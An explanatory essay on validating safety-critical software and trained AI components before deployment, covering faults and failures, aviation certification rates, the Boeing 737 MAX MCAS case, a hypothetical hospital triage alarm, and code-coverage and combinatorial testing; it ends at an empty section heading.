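# Validating AI systems before deployment in safety-critical settings, and how software faults get past testing

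## What validation is, and how a fault gets past it

Validation means checking that a system is suitable for its intended use. In safety-critical settings, where a malfunction can injure or kill, most validation has to happen before the system enters service, because even the first serious malfunction may do harm. Aircraft, hospital equipment and cars all depend on software, and some of that software now includes components that engineers produced by training a model on data instead of writing out the behaviour line by line. Both hand-written and trained components can pass their tests and still fail in use.

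One example is an alarm that must sound when a patient on a hospital ward deteriorates. *Treatment Recommendations for Clinical Deterioration on the Wards*, a study of machine-learned treatment advice, reports that delays in treating such patients are common and associated with higher mortality. These alarms commonly use a score. The Modified Early Warning Score, which *MEWS++* set out to improve on with a trained model, uses blood pressure, pulse, breathing rate, temperature and level of consciousness. The program gives points for each abnormal reading and calls a nurse when the total reaches a limit.

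### Faults and failures

Suppose the score should add a point for a pulse of 130 or more, but the programmer typed "more than 130". This mistake is a fault, meaning a defect in a requirement, a design, a program or a trained model. It may have no effect for years, until a patient has a pulse of exactly 130 and needs that point to reach the alarm threshold. The alarm then does not sound. This is a failure, an event in which the system does not do what safety requires.

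Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004), in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, add a third term, error, between these two. An error is a wrong state inside the machine, here the missing point in the total. It can disappear without harm, for instance when the next minute's reading overwrites it. They call a fault dormant until it produces an error, and active once it does. A long record without trouble may therefore mean only that nothing has yet activated the fault.

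Their definition of failure also covers a system that complies with its specification, if the specification did not adequately describe what the system was for. For example, an alarm program can match its requirements document in every detail and still leave a patient unattended.

### Verification, validation, assurance, certification

Verification is checking that a system meets its written requirements. Engineers verify the alarm by feeding it a pulse of 130 and comparing the result with the scoring table, or by having a colleague check the code against that table. Validation also covers the requirements themselves. The team has to find out whether the table identifies the patients who will deteriorate, whether a nurse at the far end of the corridor can hear the alarm, and whether she still responds quickly after nine false alarms that night. *MEWS++* explains that designers usually set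 the thresholds of such scores to catch as many real events as possible, and that staff respond more slowly as useless alarms accumulate.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and its *General Principles of Software Validation* (2002) makes the same distinction. In that document, validation includes confirming that "software specifications conform to user needs and intended uses", while testing is one of several verification activities. Newer FDA guidance replaces only one section of the document, so the definitions still apply. Many textbooks use "verification" and "validation" interchangeably, however, so readers of a "validation report" should check which activity it records.

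An accident at Warsaw airport in 1993 shows the difference between verification and validation. The designers of the Airbus A320 wanted to stop pilots from engaging reverse thrust in the air. According to *A Direct Path to Dependable Software*, which describes its account as simplified, the software had to disable reverse thrust unless it received pulses from turning wheels. The aircraft touched down on a wet runway and aquaplaned, so its wheels did not turn. The software disabled reverse thrust, as required, and the aircraft ran off the end of the runway. Verification against that requirement would have found nothing wrong, because finding the fault required someone to notice that an aircraft can be on the ground without its wheels turning.

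Such gaps are hard to close because much of what a system needs to do is never written down. Shaw (2026), in *Correctness, confidence, and context*, attributes this to knowledge that clients do not think to mention or do not know they have, and complains that most checking techniques focus on code specifications when what matters is fitness for purpose.

Assurance is the planned work that produces grounds for confidence in a system's safety. It includes verification, validation, record keeping, and the analysis of hazards (states of the system that can lead to harm). Assurance is difficult, according to FDA, because a developer cannot test forever and can hardly tell how much evidence is enough. FDA's answer is to scale the effort to the harm the device could do.

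Certification is a formal decision, by an authority or its delegate, that a product meets the rules for use. It is only as reliable as the evidence required under those rules. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) found a mixed record. Many people credit the certification of aircraft software with an excellent safety history. But in computer security, products that had passed a widely used evaluation scheme fared no better against real vulnerabilities than products that had not. The Council thought the careful engineering culture around the rules might explain part of the aircraft safety record, since it found little evidence that some of the most expensive procedures catch serious defects.

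### Why software is not like hardware

Mechanical bells in a hospital wear out one at a time, and a technician can often see a failure coming. Software has no parts that wear. FDA traces the vast majority of software problems to mistakes in design and development, because manufacturing software amounts to copying it, and copies are easy to check. Every copy has the same faults, so if an alarm's program mishandles a pulse of 130, every such alarm in every hospital will mishandle it, without warning, whenever the outcome depends on that reading. According to the National Research Council, recalls and safety alerts over software in pacemakers and implantable defibrillators affected more than 200,000 devices between 1990 and 2000.

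A backup device protects against breakdowns because two devices are unlikely to break at the same moment. But a second computer that runs the same program on the same readings gives no protection against a fault in that program, because both computers will make the same mistake together. For repeatable design faults, Avižienis and colleagues therefore call for separately designed programs that do the same job.

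The rule that the same input causes the same failure holds only if "input" includes whatever the program already has in memory. Most of the faults left in large, complex software depend on rare combinations of internal state and outside requests, so engineers struggle to reproduce them. Some programs appear to age because they fail to release memory or accumulate rounding errors until performance declines, but the underlying fault was there from the start.

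Testers also cannot try every possible input. Suppose that the alarm distinguishes 200 values of pulse, 200 of blood pressure, 60 of breathing rate, 100 of temperature and 4 levels of consciousness. That makes 960 million combinations, which a computer running a thousand tests a second could finish in eleven days. But if the alarm also compares each set of readings with the previous set, there are about 9 × 10¹⁷ pairs to test, and the same computer would need about 29 million years.

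Testing a sample of inputs helps less than one might hope because software is not continuous, as *A Direct Path to Dependable Software* stresses. A sound bridge that carries ten tonnes will also carry nine, but a program that responds correctly to one input may fail on a similar one. The alarm in the example handles pulses of 129 and 131 correctly but fails at 130.

### Six ways past the tests

A fault can survive a competent round of testing by any of these routes. The miniatures are invented.

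- The requirement is wrong. The document calls for an alarm when breathing rises above 30 breaths a minute; a patient who has had too much morphine breathes more and more slowly, and the alarm, correct to the letter, never sounds.
- Nobody tried the triggering combination. Testers check a dying battery, and they check a patient's move to another bed, but on the night the two coincide the alarm restarts with the previous patient's limits.
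- The trigger is too rare for the length of the test. About once in 50,000 hours two readings arrive at the same instant and the program freezes; a trial of 2,000 hours has roughly a 4 per cent chance of meeting that event.
- The test shares the designer's assumption. The designer believes that a sensor which falls off sends no signal, so the tester imitates a fallen sensor by cutting the signal, whereas the real one goes on repeating its last healthy value.
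- The conditions of use differ from those of the test. The trial took place in intensive care, where patients lie still; the hospital then installs the alarm on a ward where patients walk about, and movement corrupts the pulse reading.
- A later change invalidates earlier evidence. An update smooths the pulse signal to cut false alarms and delays it by five minutes, while the file still holds a thick stack of passed tests for the old version.

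Two real cases closely resemble the third and sixth miniatures. In September 2004 the voice system at an air traffic control centre in Palmdale, California, shut down when a countdown timer in its software reached zero. No test shorter than the countdown could have revealed the fault. The aviation authority already knew of the fault and had ordered a restart every 30 days, but staff did not follow the order. The backup failed within a minute of starting, and aircraft came closer together than the rules allow at least five times, according to a newspaper account that the National Research Council cites.

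The other case is from July 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike sent out a flawed update to a configuration file that caused outages on 8.5 million Windows systems, including some in hospitals and airlines. The company's first analysis, in Shaw's paraphrase, was that it had validated the code in February and had released only data since.

It is hard to say how often each route matters, because most software failures go unrecorded. The National Research Council judged that mistakes in gathering and analysing requirements are by far the largest class of problems, and cited a study of fatal accidents in which coding bugs accounted for only 3 per cent of the failures due to developers' mistakes. The FDA attributed 242 of 3,140 medical device recalls between 1992 and 1998 to software, and 192 of those 242 to defects introduced by changes after the first release. The two counts are compatible,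 because the first sorts faults by the kind of mistake and the second by when they were introduced, and a change can easily introduce a wrong requirement. Both counts are old, and recalls are an imperfect measure of failures. Still, they suggest that a team that only checks the first release's code against its requirements will miss most of the problems.

### When the behaviour comes from data

Hospitals have a reason to replace the score with a trained model. *Machine Learning–Based Early Warning Systems for Clinical Deterioration*, a review of 24 studies, notes that such models can use trends and relationships between readings that a sum of points cannot capture. Engineers typically collect the records of past patients and label each with what happened to the patient. They then run a training procedure that adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs fit the labels well, without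 anyone writing a rule about breathing rate.

This leaves the tester without a complete specification. In conventional engineering, every component has a written account of what it should do. A trained component has training examples instead, as the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) explains, and these are always incomplete because nobody can collect every possible combination of inputs. The tester can check the score against its table for any reading, but she can check the model only on patients whose outcome is known. For everyone else, she has to assume that a patient who falls between two known cases should get an answer between theirs, and that the model will give it, which some learning algorithms do not do easily.

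A learned model is also harder to review. In the score program, a careful colleague can read the line that awards a point for a fast pulse and spot the slip at 130. A neural network, the usual form of such a model, holds a very long list of numbers, none of which corresponds to a readable rule. So a model can be right for a bad reason without anyone noticing. The National Academies mention a system for telling bears from dogs that turned out to rely on snow in the background. An alarm model could similarly learn to treat frequent readings as a sign of danger, because worried nurses take a patient's readings more often. It would do well on old records but badly on a ward where a machine takes readings every minute.

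Small changes in the input can also alter the output. Researchers have fooled computer vision systems in the real world with stickers. A conventional program's output can change abruptly too, as the pulse of 130 shows, but the change happens at a threshold that an engineer can find in the code and test from both sides. Nobody has a list of such thresholds for a large network.

The word "fault" is harder to apply to trained components, because they make mistakes at a significant rate even when training went as planned. A missed patient may not come from a defect that anyone could correct on its own, so designers have to expect some wrong answers and handle them elsewhere in the system. Shaw similarly concludes that any assurance about the outputs of generative AI, such as text or code, can only be probabilistic, because those outputs are predictions.

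Faults in a trained model can get past testing by any of the six routes, and distribution shift, a difference between the test data and the data the model receives in use, makes the fifth more likely. Designers can add a detector that flags unfamiliar patients. But any estimate of how well the detector works assumes that the unfamiliar cases in the test resemble those that will appear in use, and the National Academies accept that nobody can check this before deployment.

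### The order of the work

Because testing alone is not enough to validate a system, the FDA advises using a mix of methods and, where possible, having people who did not design the system check it. If the team finds a fault late, it returns to an earlier step. The steps are roughly as follows.

1. State the safety claim: the conditions of use, the hazards and the failure rate people can tolerate.
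2. Test the conventional code, and measure how much of it the tests exercised.
3. Test any trained model on data it has not seen.
4. Count failure-free operation, on the real system and in simulation.
5. Prove what mathematics can prove about the model, and add safeguards for when it fails.
6. If the system contains a general-purpose model, such as a large language model, test it for the behaviour its wide range of uses could bring out.
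7. Write the safety case, a structured argument from the evidence that the system is safe enough, and have others try to break it.
8. Obtain the regulator's decision, where the law requires one.
9. Release in stages, watch the system in use, and validate every change.

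## Stating the safety claim: conditions of use, hazards and tolerable failure rates

The first task in validation is to write a claim that evidence could refute. "The alarm is safe" is not a usable claim, because no test result could contradict it. A usable claim states that a particular system, under specified operating conditions, causes a specified harm no more often than a stated rate. A trial that found the harm occurring at twice that rate would refute the claim.

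### Operating conditions

Operating conditions are the stated range of places, users, inputs and circumstances in which people may use the system. For an aircraft, much of that range is in the flight manual. *System Design and Analysis* (US Federal Aviation Administration, 2024) explains how manufacturers of large aircraft can show that their systems are safe. Manufacturers have to show that essential equipment works throughout the range in the manual, including during emergency procedures, and in the turbulence, lightning and rain that the aircraft can reasonably be expected to meet.

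The conditions of use for an AI system need a more detailed description than a manual would give, because a trained model may react to features that no manual would mention. In *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, Wiesbrock (2026) shows how to write one for a system that detects obstacles in front of a train. The description begins with the type of line (regional, high-speed or freight). It then divides the track into segments and classifies each one by length, curvature and direction. It classifies signals by type, state, height, and position along and to one side of the track, and treats weather, road crossings and other vehicles similarly. Each combination of these classes is one kind of situation, so a tester can check whether the test set includes it.

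The description must also state how often each situation occurs, because the measured error rate depends on the mix of situations tested. Wiesbrock imagines a program that recognises 95 per cent of cats and 85 per cent of dogs, and a supplier who has promised 90 per cent accuracy in Germany. A tester who picks 900 cats and 100 dogs would measure 94 per cent and pass the program. Another who picks 100 cats and 900 dogs would measure 86 per cent and reject it. With Germany's ratio of about three dogs to four cats, the accuracy is 90.7 per cent.

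"For use in hospitals" is vague in the same way. According to the National Academies, developers often train medical imaging systems on data from a university hospital, and hospitals with many military veterans or rural patients then install them. Cases that were rare in the training data are common at these hospitals, so the error rate rises.

An accurate average failure rate can hide a dangerously high rate in one subgroup. If a failure matters only in one phase of flight, such as landing, the FAA requires the manufacturer to meet the limit in that phase and doesn't allow it to average the risk over the whole flight. Developers of AI systems could apply the same rule to each group of patients or type of road.

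Something also has to detect when the system leaves its operating conditions. The National Academies give the example of a driver assistance system for motorways, in daylight and good weather. It could use satellite positioning to identify the road and a camera to check for fog. But if a trained model interprets the camera image, the model will sometimes miss the fog, and the car will keep driving outside its operating conditions. New things also appear within those conditions, such as a type of vehicle that did not exist when the developers collected their data. Wiesbrock accepts that nobody can realistically divide situations into classes so fine that every situation in a class is equally difficult, but reports that even a rough statistical description gives better test results than none.

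### From hazards to requirements

Analysts begin by listing hazards. In aviation, they go through the aircraft's functions one by one and ask what would happen if each stopped or worked wrongly. For example, reverse thrust, the function involved in the 1993 Warsaw accident, could engage in the air or fail to engage after touchdown. Analysts do this early, before they know how engineers will build the function, and update the list as the design develops. They also have to consider functions together, since several losses that are minor on their own may be dangerous in combination.

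The next step is to rate each hazard's severity by its effects on the aircraft, the crew, the passengers and people on the ground. Severity depends on the circumstances. For example, losing reverse thrust may be harmless on a long, dry runway but fatal on a short, wet one. The FAA also lets analysts consider the crew's ability to notice and correct a problem, which can lower the rating.

The severity of a hazard then determines its tolerable rate, which engineers divide among the components. A common tool for this is a fault tree, which starts from the hazard and works back to the combinations of component failures that could cause it. Another is failure modes and effects analysis, which starts from the ways each component can fail and works forward to the effects. Engineers also use these analyses to write requirements, for example that the software must block reverse thrust until it has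 evidence that the aircraft is on the ground.

A new requirement can create a new hazard. At Warsaw, the rule about turning wheels protected against reverse thrust in the air but also prevented it on a flooded runway. Analysts need to check each new requirement against every listed hazard.

### One catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours

The FAA uses the following scale. The rates are orders of magnitude, and each is the average for one type of failure over the fleet's flying hours.

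| Severity | Typical effect | Highest tolerable rate |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 flight hours |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Crew too overloaded to work reliably, or a small number of deaths | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion |

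The last figure goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s the British aviation authority put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours, and estimated that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. That gave a limit of one per 10 million flight hours for all system causes together. It proved impractical to analyse every hazard and add up the total, so the authority assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 possible types of catastrophic system failure and gave each an equal share of the limit, one per billion flight hours.

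The limit is strict for a single failure type, but it applies to each type separately, so it allows a higher total risk for the whole aircraft. Suppose 1,000 aircraft each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, or 90 million hours in all. One failure type at the limit has about a 9 per cent chance of occurring in that time. A hundred of them, all at the limit, would cause about nine accidents. The FAA does not treat these numbers as targets for accident rates, and says experience in service has shown the resulting level of safety to be acceptable.

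Engineers calculate the rate by multiplying the probabilities of separate failures, rather than flying a billion hours before approval to confirm it. In one of the FAA's examples, a catastrophe requires two parts to fail. The first may already have failed without anyone noticing, but regular checks keep the chance of that to one in 1,000. The second fails once in a million hours, so the calculated rate of catastrophe is once in a billion hours.

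Multiplying failure probabilities is valid only if the failures are independent. One faulty sensor that supplies several systems can give them all wrong data, and one design mistake can disable both a device and its backup. The FAA therefore also requires that no single failure cause a catastrophe, however unlikely it is, with narrow exceptions such as physically implausible failures. A low calculated probability is also not enough if experience shows that the failure can happen.

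### How the scale treats software

Engineers can use records of similar valves to estimate how often a valve will stick. They have no comparable figure for a mistake in a new program, so the FAA does not ask for one. Instead, it accepts "development assurance", which is planned work to find and correct mistakes in requirements, design and code. This work is more rigorous when the possible consequences are more serious. The usual guide for aircraft software is DO-178C, an industry document. *Ensuring the Compliance of Avionics Software with DO-178C* (2017) explains that it has five levels, from A for software whose failure could be catastrophic to E for software whose failure would not affect safety.

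Level A therefore describes how carefully people worked. It does not show that the program fails less than once in a billion hours, and reviewers should be suspicious of anyone who says it does. Ladkin (2005), in *Taking Software Seriously*, reported that good practice at the time left up to one defect per 1,000 lines of delivered code, and that the best project he knew of left one per 25,000. He also argued that nobody had shown a reliable link between following a model development process and the quality of the product, and advised developers to stop claiming extremely low failure rates that they could not demonstrate. His defect figures are old, but extremely low failure rates are still difficult to measure.

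The severity rating determines the tolerable failure rate for hardware, the amount of work on software and the depth of the safety analysis. If the rating is too low, all three will be inadequate, even if everyone does the prescribed work well.

### Accidents without a broken part

Fault trees are good at finding combinations of broken parts, but they are less helpful for an accident like the one at Warsaw, where nothing had broken. The FAA tells analysts to consider mistakes in requirements, though it relies mainly on development assurance to catch them.

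Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed a method for such accidents called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). Its starting point is that accidents come from unsafe control, which may or may not involve a broken part. Analysts begin with the hazards, as before. They then draw a diagram of everything that gives commands, including people, with the commands it can give and the information it receives. For each command they ask four questions:

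- Is it dangerous if the command does not come?
- Is it dangerous if the command does come?
- Is it dangerous if the command comes too early, too late or in the wrong order?
- Is it dangerous if the command stops too soon or lasts too long?

Finally, analysts look for how each dangerous case could arise, including when every part works. Very often, the information behind the command does not match reality. In the Warsaw case, the first question is what happens if the command that permits reverse thrust does not come after landing. Analysts would then look for reasons the software might treat a landed aircraft as airborne, such as a wheel that slides without turning. They would then add a requirement for some other sign of landing.

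STPA does not produce a failure rate, so it cannot show that an aircraft meets the limit of one in a billion. It also depends on a complete diagram and on people who know enough about runways to think of standing water. Engineers who need a failure rate as well as a search for bad requirements have to do a separate analysis to estimate the rate.

### MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX

One Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018 and another crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019. The crashes killed 346 people, according to Flight Safety Foundation's *NTSB Urges Changes in Aircraft Design Assessments* (2019). In both accidents, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) repeatedly pushed the nose down when it should not have.

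The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, and in some manoeuvres they made its nose rise too readily. Flight-control software called MCAS was meant to counteract this. It relied on a sensor that measured the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. When the sensor showed too steep an angle, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. Pilots could reverse the movement with a switch or cut off the motor that drove the stabilizer.

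The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. Indonesian investigators found that this made the system vulnerable to a sensor fault, and that a replacement sensor on the plane that crashed off Indonesia was miscalibrated (Los Angeles Times, *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash*, 2019).

Boeing had also made MCAS more powerful during development. The company first intended it for high speeds, where a small stabilizer movement has a large effect, and later extended it to low speeds, where the stabilizer has to move further. The final version could move the stabilizer by 2.5 degrees in one activation, and could activate again if the sensor still showed a steep angle after the pilot had corrected the movement.

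In its hazard assessment, Boeing rated unintended activation of MCAS as "major", two steps below catastrophic, on the assumption that pilots would correct the problem. AirlineRatings, quoting the Indonesian investigators' report, explains that Boeing followed FAA guidance in assuming that pilots would respond within three seconds, but the Lion Air crew took longer.

On the scale above, a major failure is allowed to occur about once in 100,000 flight hours, and the ban on single failures does not apply to it. A catastrophic rating would have ruled out reliance on one sensor. The major rating also affected the tests most likely to show that it was wrong. According to the Indonesian investigators, the rating was why Boeing did not try the full 2.5 degrees of movement, or repeated activations, in a flight simulator.

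The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined the assumption about pilots in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). The NTSB's chairman said in a statement that the pilots had not responded as the manufacturer and the regulator expected, and pointed to the many alarms they faced at once. The bad sensor reading caused several of those alarms, because other systems, including the stall warning, also used it. The problem would have been easy for pilots who knew that the stabilizer was moving by mistake, but the pilots on these flights first had to work out which of several warnings to believe. FAA guidance had allowed manufacturers to make assumptions about pilots' responses without clear direction on multiple alarms, according to AIN's *Test Assumptions Faulty During 737 Max Design, Says NTSB* (2019).

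This explains how MCAS could pass tests against its requirements. A tester who supplied a high angle reading would expect the stabilizer to move, and it would. The safety assessment falsely stated that a single activation was the case to worry about and that a pilot would deal with it in three seconds. Neither statement was a requirement for any component, so no component test could have shown that they were false. The FAA, which had delegated part of the certification work to Boeing's staff, accepted the assessment.

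A fault tree would have shown the reliance on a single sensor, but the "major" rating made that acceptable. STPA would have included the pilots in the diagram and raised the question of what happens if MCAS pushes the nose down again after the pilots correct it. No one can know whether Boeing's engineers would have answered that question correctly.

The FAA's 2024 guidance is stricter. Manufacturers now have to check that pilots will recognise a warning and have a reasonable chance of acting in time, and consider what happens if the pilots act late or not at all. But the FAA still considers it infeasible to calculate the probability of pilot error. Once specialists judge an action to be reasonable, the analysis may still assume that pilots will always take it, even if the specialists are wrong.

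### A claim for a triage alarm

Suppose that a group of hospitals wants to replace its early warning score with a trained model that tells nurses which patients to see first. All the figures below are invented. The claim might read:

> Version 4 of the alarm, with its monitors and pagers, serves the adult medical and surgical wards of three named hospitals, where each nurse has at most eight patients. For every 100,000 patient-days, no more than 10 patients have a cardiac arrest, an emergency transfer to intensive care or an unexpected death without a nurse at the bedside in the hour before it.

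The hazard is that a patient deteriorates without a nurse's attention. The hospitals set the limit at 10 such cases per 100,000 patient-days because their records show 15 with the old score, and they want the new system to be clearly better.

To divide this limit among the components, the team needs two more figures. About 500 patients deteriorate in 100,000 patient-days. In nine out of ten cases that the old score misses, a nurse on a routine round notices in time. The new system can therefore miss 100 of the 500 and still leave only 10 unattended. The team allocates 80 of these misses to the model, 10 to the monitors and pagers, and 10 to nurses who do not hear a call or cannot come. The model therefore has to identify at least 420 of the 500, or 84 per cent.

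Some patients take beta blockers, drugs that slow the heart and can hide a racing pulse. If they account for 25 of the 500, the model could miss all of them and still meet its average target. The team therefore also requires the model to catch 84 per cent of the patients in this group, and in any other group in which the usual signs are unreliable.

| What the team has to show | Evidence it would need |
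|---|---|
| The model identifies 84 per cent of deteriorating patients, in every named group | Results on patients from these wards whose records played no part in training |
| Monitors and pagers lose no more than 10 calls in 500 | Tests with loose sensors, flat batteries and network faults |
| Nurses fail to answer no more than 10 calls in 500 | Trials on working wards, including busy nights, with a count of false alarms |
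| Nurses on rounds still notice nine out of ten missed patients | Observation of rounds after the alarm arrives |
| The wards stay within the stated conditions | Regular checks of staffing, equipment and patient mix |
| No more than 10 patients per 100,000 patient-days go unattended | Records from many wards, since one full 30-bed ward would take nine years to reach 100,000 patient-days |

The fourth row resembles the three-second assumption about pilots. The figure of nine out of ten comes from wards using the old score. Nurses may make fewer rounds once they trust the new alarm, and the patients the model misses may have readings that also look normal to nurses. If nurses notice eight out of ten instead of nine, 20 patients per 100,000 patient-days go unattended. That is twice the limit and worse than the old score, even though the model, monitors and pagers all meet their requirements.

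## Testing the conventional code

Most of the code in an AI product is ordinary code that programmers wrote by hand. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley et al., 2015), which describes Google's experience, estimates that machine learning might make up at most 5 per cent of the code in a mature system. In the triage alarm, a trained model turns a patient's readings into a risk score. Ordinary code collects the readings, converts their units, handles missing ones and pages a nurse if the score passes a limit. If that code sends a temperature in Fahrenheit to a model trained on Celsius, the score will be wrong however good the model is.

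DO-178C, the guide to aircraft software introduced above, is among the most demanding sets of rules for testing such code.

### Tests that come from requirements

Under DO-178C, engineers break each software requirement down into more detailed ones until a programmer can write code from them. They keep records linking every requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. Testers write their tests from the requirements because tests based on the code can repeat its mistakes. Suppose a requirement gives a point for a pulse of 130 or more, but the programmer writes "more than 130". A tester working from the requirement will try 129, 130 and 131 and find the error, whereas one working from the code would expect no point at 130 and miss it.

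Some tests use normal inputs. Others, called robustness tests, use inputs that should not occur, such as a negative pulse, two readings in the wrong order, or a message that arrives while the program is still starting. Teams run at least some tests on the flight computer, or a close copy, because a program can behave differently on different hardware.

Reviewers also read the requirements, the code and the tests. They look for requirements that are ambiguous, contradictory or untestable. For the most critical software, someone other than the author has to do much of this checking. Reviewers can find a contradiction before anyone writes code, whereas a test can only check the program against whichever requirement the tester had in mind.

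### Measuring what the tests have exercised

After running the requirements-based tests, engineers measure structural coverage, the share of the code that those tests exercised. A tool typically adds markers to the program and records which ones the tests reach. If some code has not run, the team has to find out why. A test or a requirement may be missing. The code may serve no purpose, in which case the team removes it. It may also belong to another version of the aircraft, in which case the team has to show that it cannot run by accident on this one.

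The standard uses three measures of coverage. Level C software, whose failure could have major effects, needs statement coverage. Level B adds decision coverage, and level A adds modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). Level D has no coverage requirement.

Suppose the triage alarm has this requirement: page a nurse if the risk score is above the limit, and either no page has gone out in the last 30 minutes or the score has risen since the last page. The code might be:

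```
if high_score and (no_recent_page or score_risen):
    page_nurse()
```

Three conditions, each true or false, make eight cases. The last column of the table shows what happens if the programmer leaves out the brackets. Most programming languages apply "and" before "or", so the faulty program pages a nurse whenever the first two conditions are both true or the third is true.

| Case | High score | No recent page | Score risen | Correct program | Brackets missing |
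|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | true | page | page |
| 2 | true | true | false | page | page |
| 3 | true | false | true | page | page |
| 4 | true | false | false | no page | no page |
| 5 | false | true | true | no page | **page** |
| 6 | false | true | false | no page | no page |
| 7 | false | false | true | no page | **page** |
| 8 | false | false | false | no page | no page |

*Statement coverage* means that every statement has run at least once. Case 1 is enough, because it reaches both lines.

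*Decision coverage* also requires every decision to have evaluated to both true and false. Cases 1 and 8 achieve that, but a program in which the programmer had typed "and" instead of "or" would still pass both cases.

*Modified condition/decision coverage* requires tests showing that each condition can change the outcome while the others stay the same. Cases 2 and 6 do this for the high score, because only the score differs between them and only case 2 leads to a page. Cases 2 and 4 do it for the recent page, and cases 3 and 4 for the rise in the score. Four tests are therefore enough, and case 2 exposes the mistaken "and". A decision with 20 conditions needs at least 21 tests, while testing every case would take more than a million.

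### Full coverage with the fault still there

Those four tests (2, 3, 4 and 6) do not find the missing brackets, because the faulty program gives the right answer in all four. The coverage tool, which measures the program as written, also reports full MC/DC, because the same tests show the effect of each condition in the faulty version too. The alarm then goes into use on the wards and calls nurses to low-risk patients whose scores have risen slightly. A tester who had used cases 3 and 7 for the high score, which the standard equally allows, would have found the fault.

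A second program has a different kind of fault:

```
rise = (pulse_now - pulse_before) / minutes_between
if rise > 5:
    page_nurse()
```

One test with a fast rise and one with a slow rise give full coverage by all three measures. But if two readings arrive in the same minute, the program divides by zero and stops. The programmer should have written a check for this, but structural coverage cannot reveal that it is missing because the tool only counts code that exists. The tester's best chance of finding the fault is a requirement that specifies how close together readings can be, or a robustness test by someone who thinks of this case.

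Studies disagree about how much the coverage measures help find faults. Dupuy and Leveson (2000) tested the control software of a scientific satellite, HETE-2, against its requirements, then added tests to fill the gaps in MC/DC coverage. The added tests found important errors that the earlier ones had missed. Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014) generated thousands of test sets for five large Java programs and counted how many artificial faults each set caught. Sets with higher coverage caught more, but mostly because they contained more tests. Among sets of the same size, the correlation between coverage and faults caught was low to moderate.

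The two results are consistent if coverage is more useful for finding gaps than as a score to maximise. In the satellite study, people examined each gap to ask what was missing. A team that writes tests only to reach 100 per cent coverage skips this step.

### Faults that need a combination

The missing brackets matter only when two conditions coincide: the score is below the limit and has risen since the last page. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) counted how many conditions had to coincide to trigger faults reported in recalled medical devices, a web browser, a web server and a large NASA database system. The count was two for a ventilator that could fail when its altitude setting was zero and its air flow was below 2.2 litres a minute.

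| Conditions needed | Medical devices | Browser | Web server | NASA database |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 66% | 29% | 42% | 68% |
| Two or fewer | 97% | 76% | 70% | 93% |
| Three or fewer | 99% | 95% | 89% | 98% |
| Four or fewer | 100% | 97% | 96% | 100% |
| Six or fewer | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

None of the faults needed a combination of more than six conditions. This is encouraging, because covering every small combination takes far fewer tests than covering every possible combination. Suppose four things about the hospital alarm can vary, and each has three possible values. Testing everything would take 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 tests. The following nine tests include every pair of values for any two of the four.

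| Test | Sensor | Network | Power | Event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | finger clip | cable | mains | none |
| 2 | finger clip | Wi-Fi | full battery | patient changes bed |
| 3 | finger clip | mobile | low battery | nurse changes limits |
| 4 | ear clip | cable | full battery | nurse changes limits |
| 5 | ear clip | Wi-Fi | low battery | none |
| 6 | ear clip | mobile | mains | patient changes bed |
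| 7 | chest patch | cable | low battery | patient changes bed |
| 8 | chest patch | Wi-Fi | mains | nurse changes limits |
| 9 | chest patch | mobile | full battery | none |

Test 7 combines a low battery with a change of bed, the combination that testers missed in one of the examples above. The number of tests avoided grows quickly with the number of settings. Ten settings with two values each have 1,024 combinations, but six well-chosen tests cover every pair of values.

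Faults that need three conditions are harder to catch by testing pairs. The nine tests include only 36 of the 108 possible groups of three, so they have a one-in-three chance of including any particular group. Based on the counts by Kuhn and colleagues, a team that tested every pair and nothing more could expect to miss about 3 per cent of the faults in the medical devices and 30 per cent of those in the web server. These figures may be too low, because they come from faults that someone had already found and explained, and a fault that needs eight conditions is less likely to be among them.

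The tester also has to think of the right things to vary. Few people would list leap seconds, the single seconds that timekeepers occasionally add to Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), most recently at the end of 2016. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2023) describes a software error that made satellite navigation receivers on Boeing aircraft reset after a leap second. The FAA (2025) says it issued its final rule on the problem because of reports from Boeing that receivers had reset simultaneously.

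A fault can also depend on the order of events, which a table of settings does not capture. On 21 June 2022, a United Airlines Boeing 737 MAX was approaching Pittsburgh when air traffic control changed its runway twice. Each time, the first officer entered the new approach into the flight management computers, which store the route and provide guidance along it. Both computers then reset at the same time and sent no valid data for 23 seconds. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* traces the reset to a particular sequence in the stored route, in which a stretch to be flown on headings from the controller, combined with a gap in the route, came before a waypoint with a required level of navigational accuracy. This sequence caused a numerical error in the software's model of the Earth's shape. An earlier software update that refined the model had introduced the fault.

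The first officer tried to restore the guidance while the captain flew on by sight. They landed on the wrong runway, parallel to the intended one and about 1,200 feet to its left. None of the 174 people on board was hurt. The NTSB found that the incident happened because the crew misidentified the runway, and that the distraction of the reset was a contributing factor. The manufacturer already knew of the fault, and a corrected version had been available for about a month.

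### What remains after certification-grade testing

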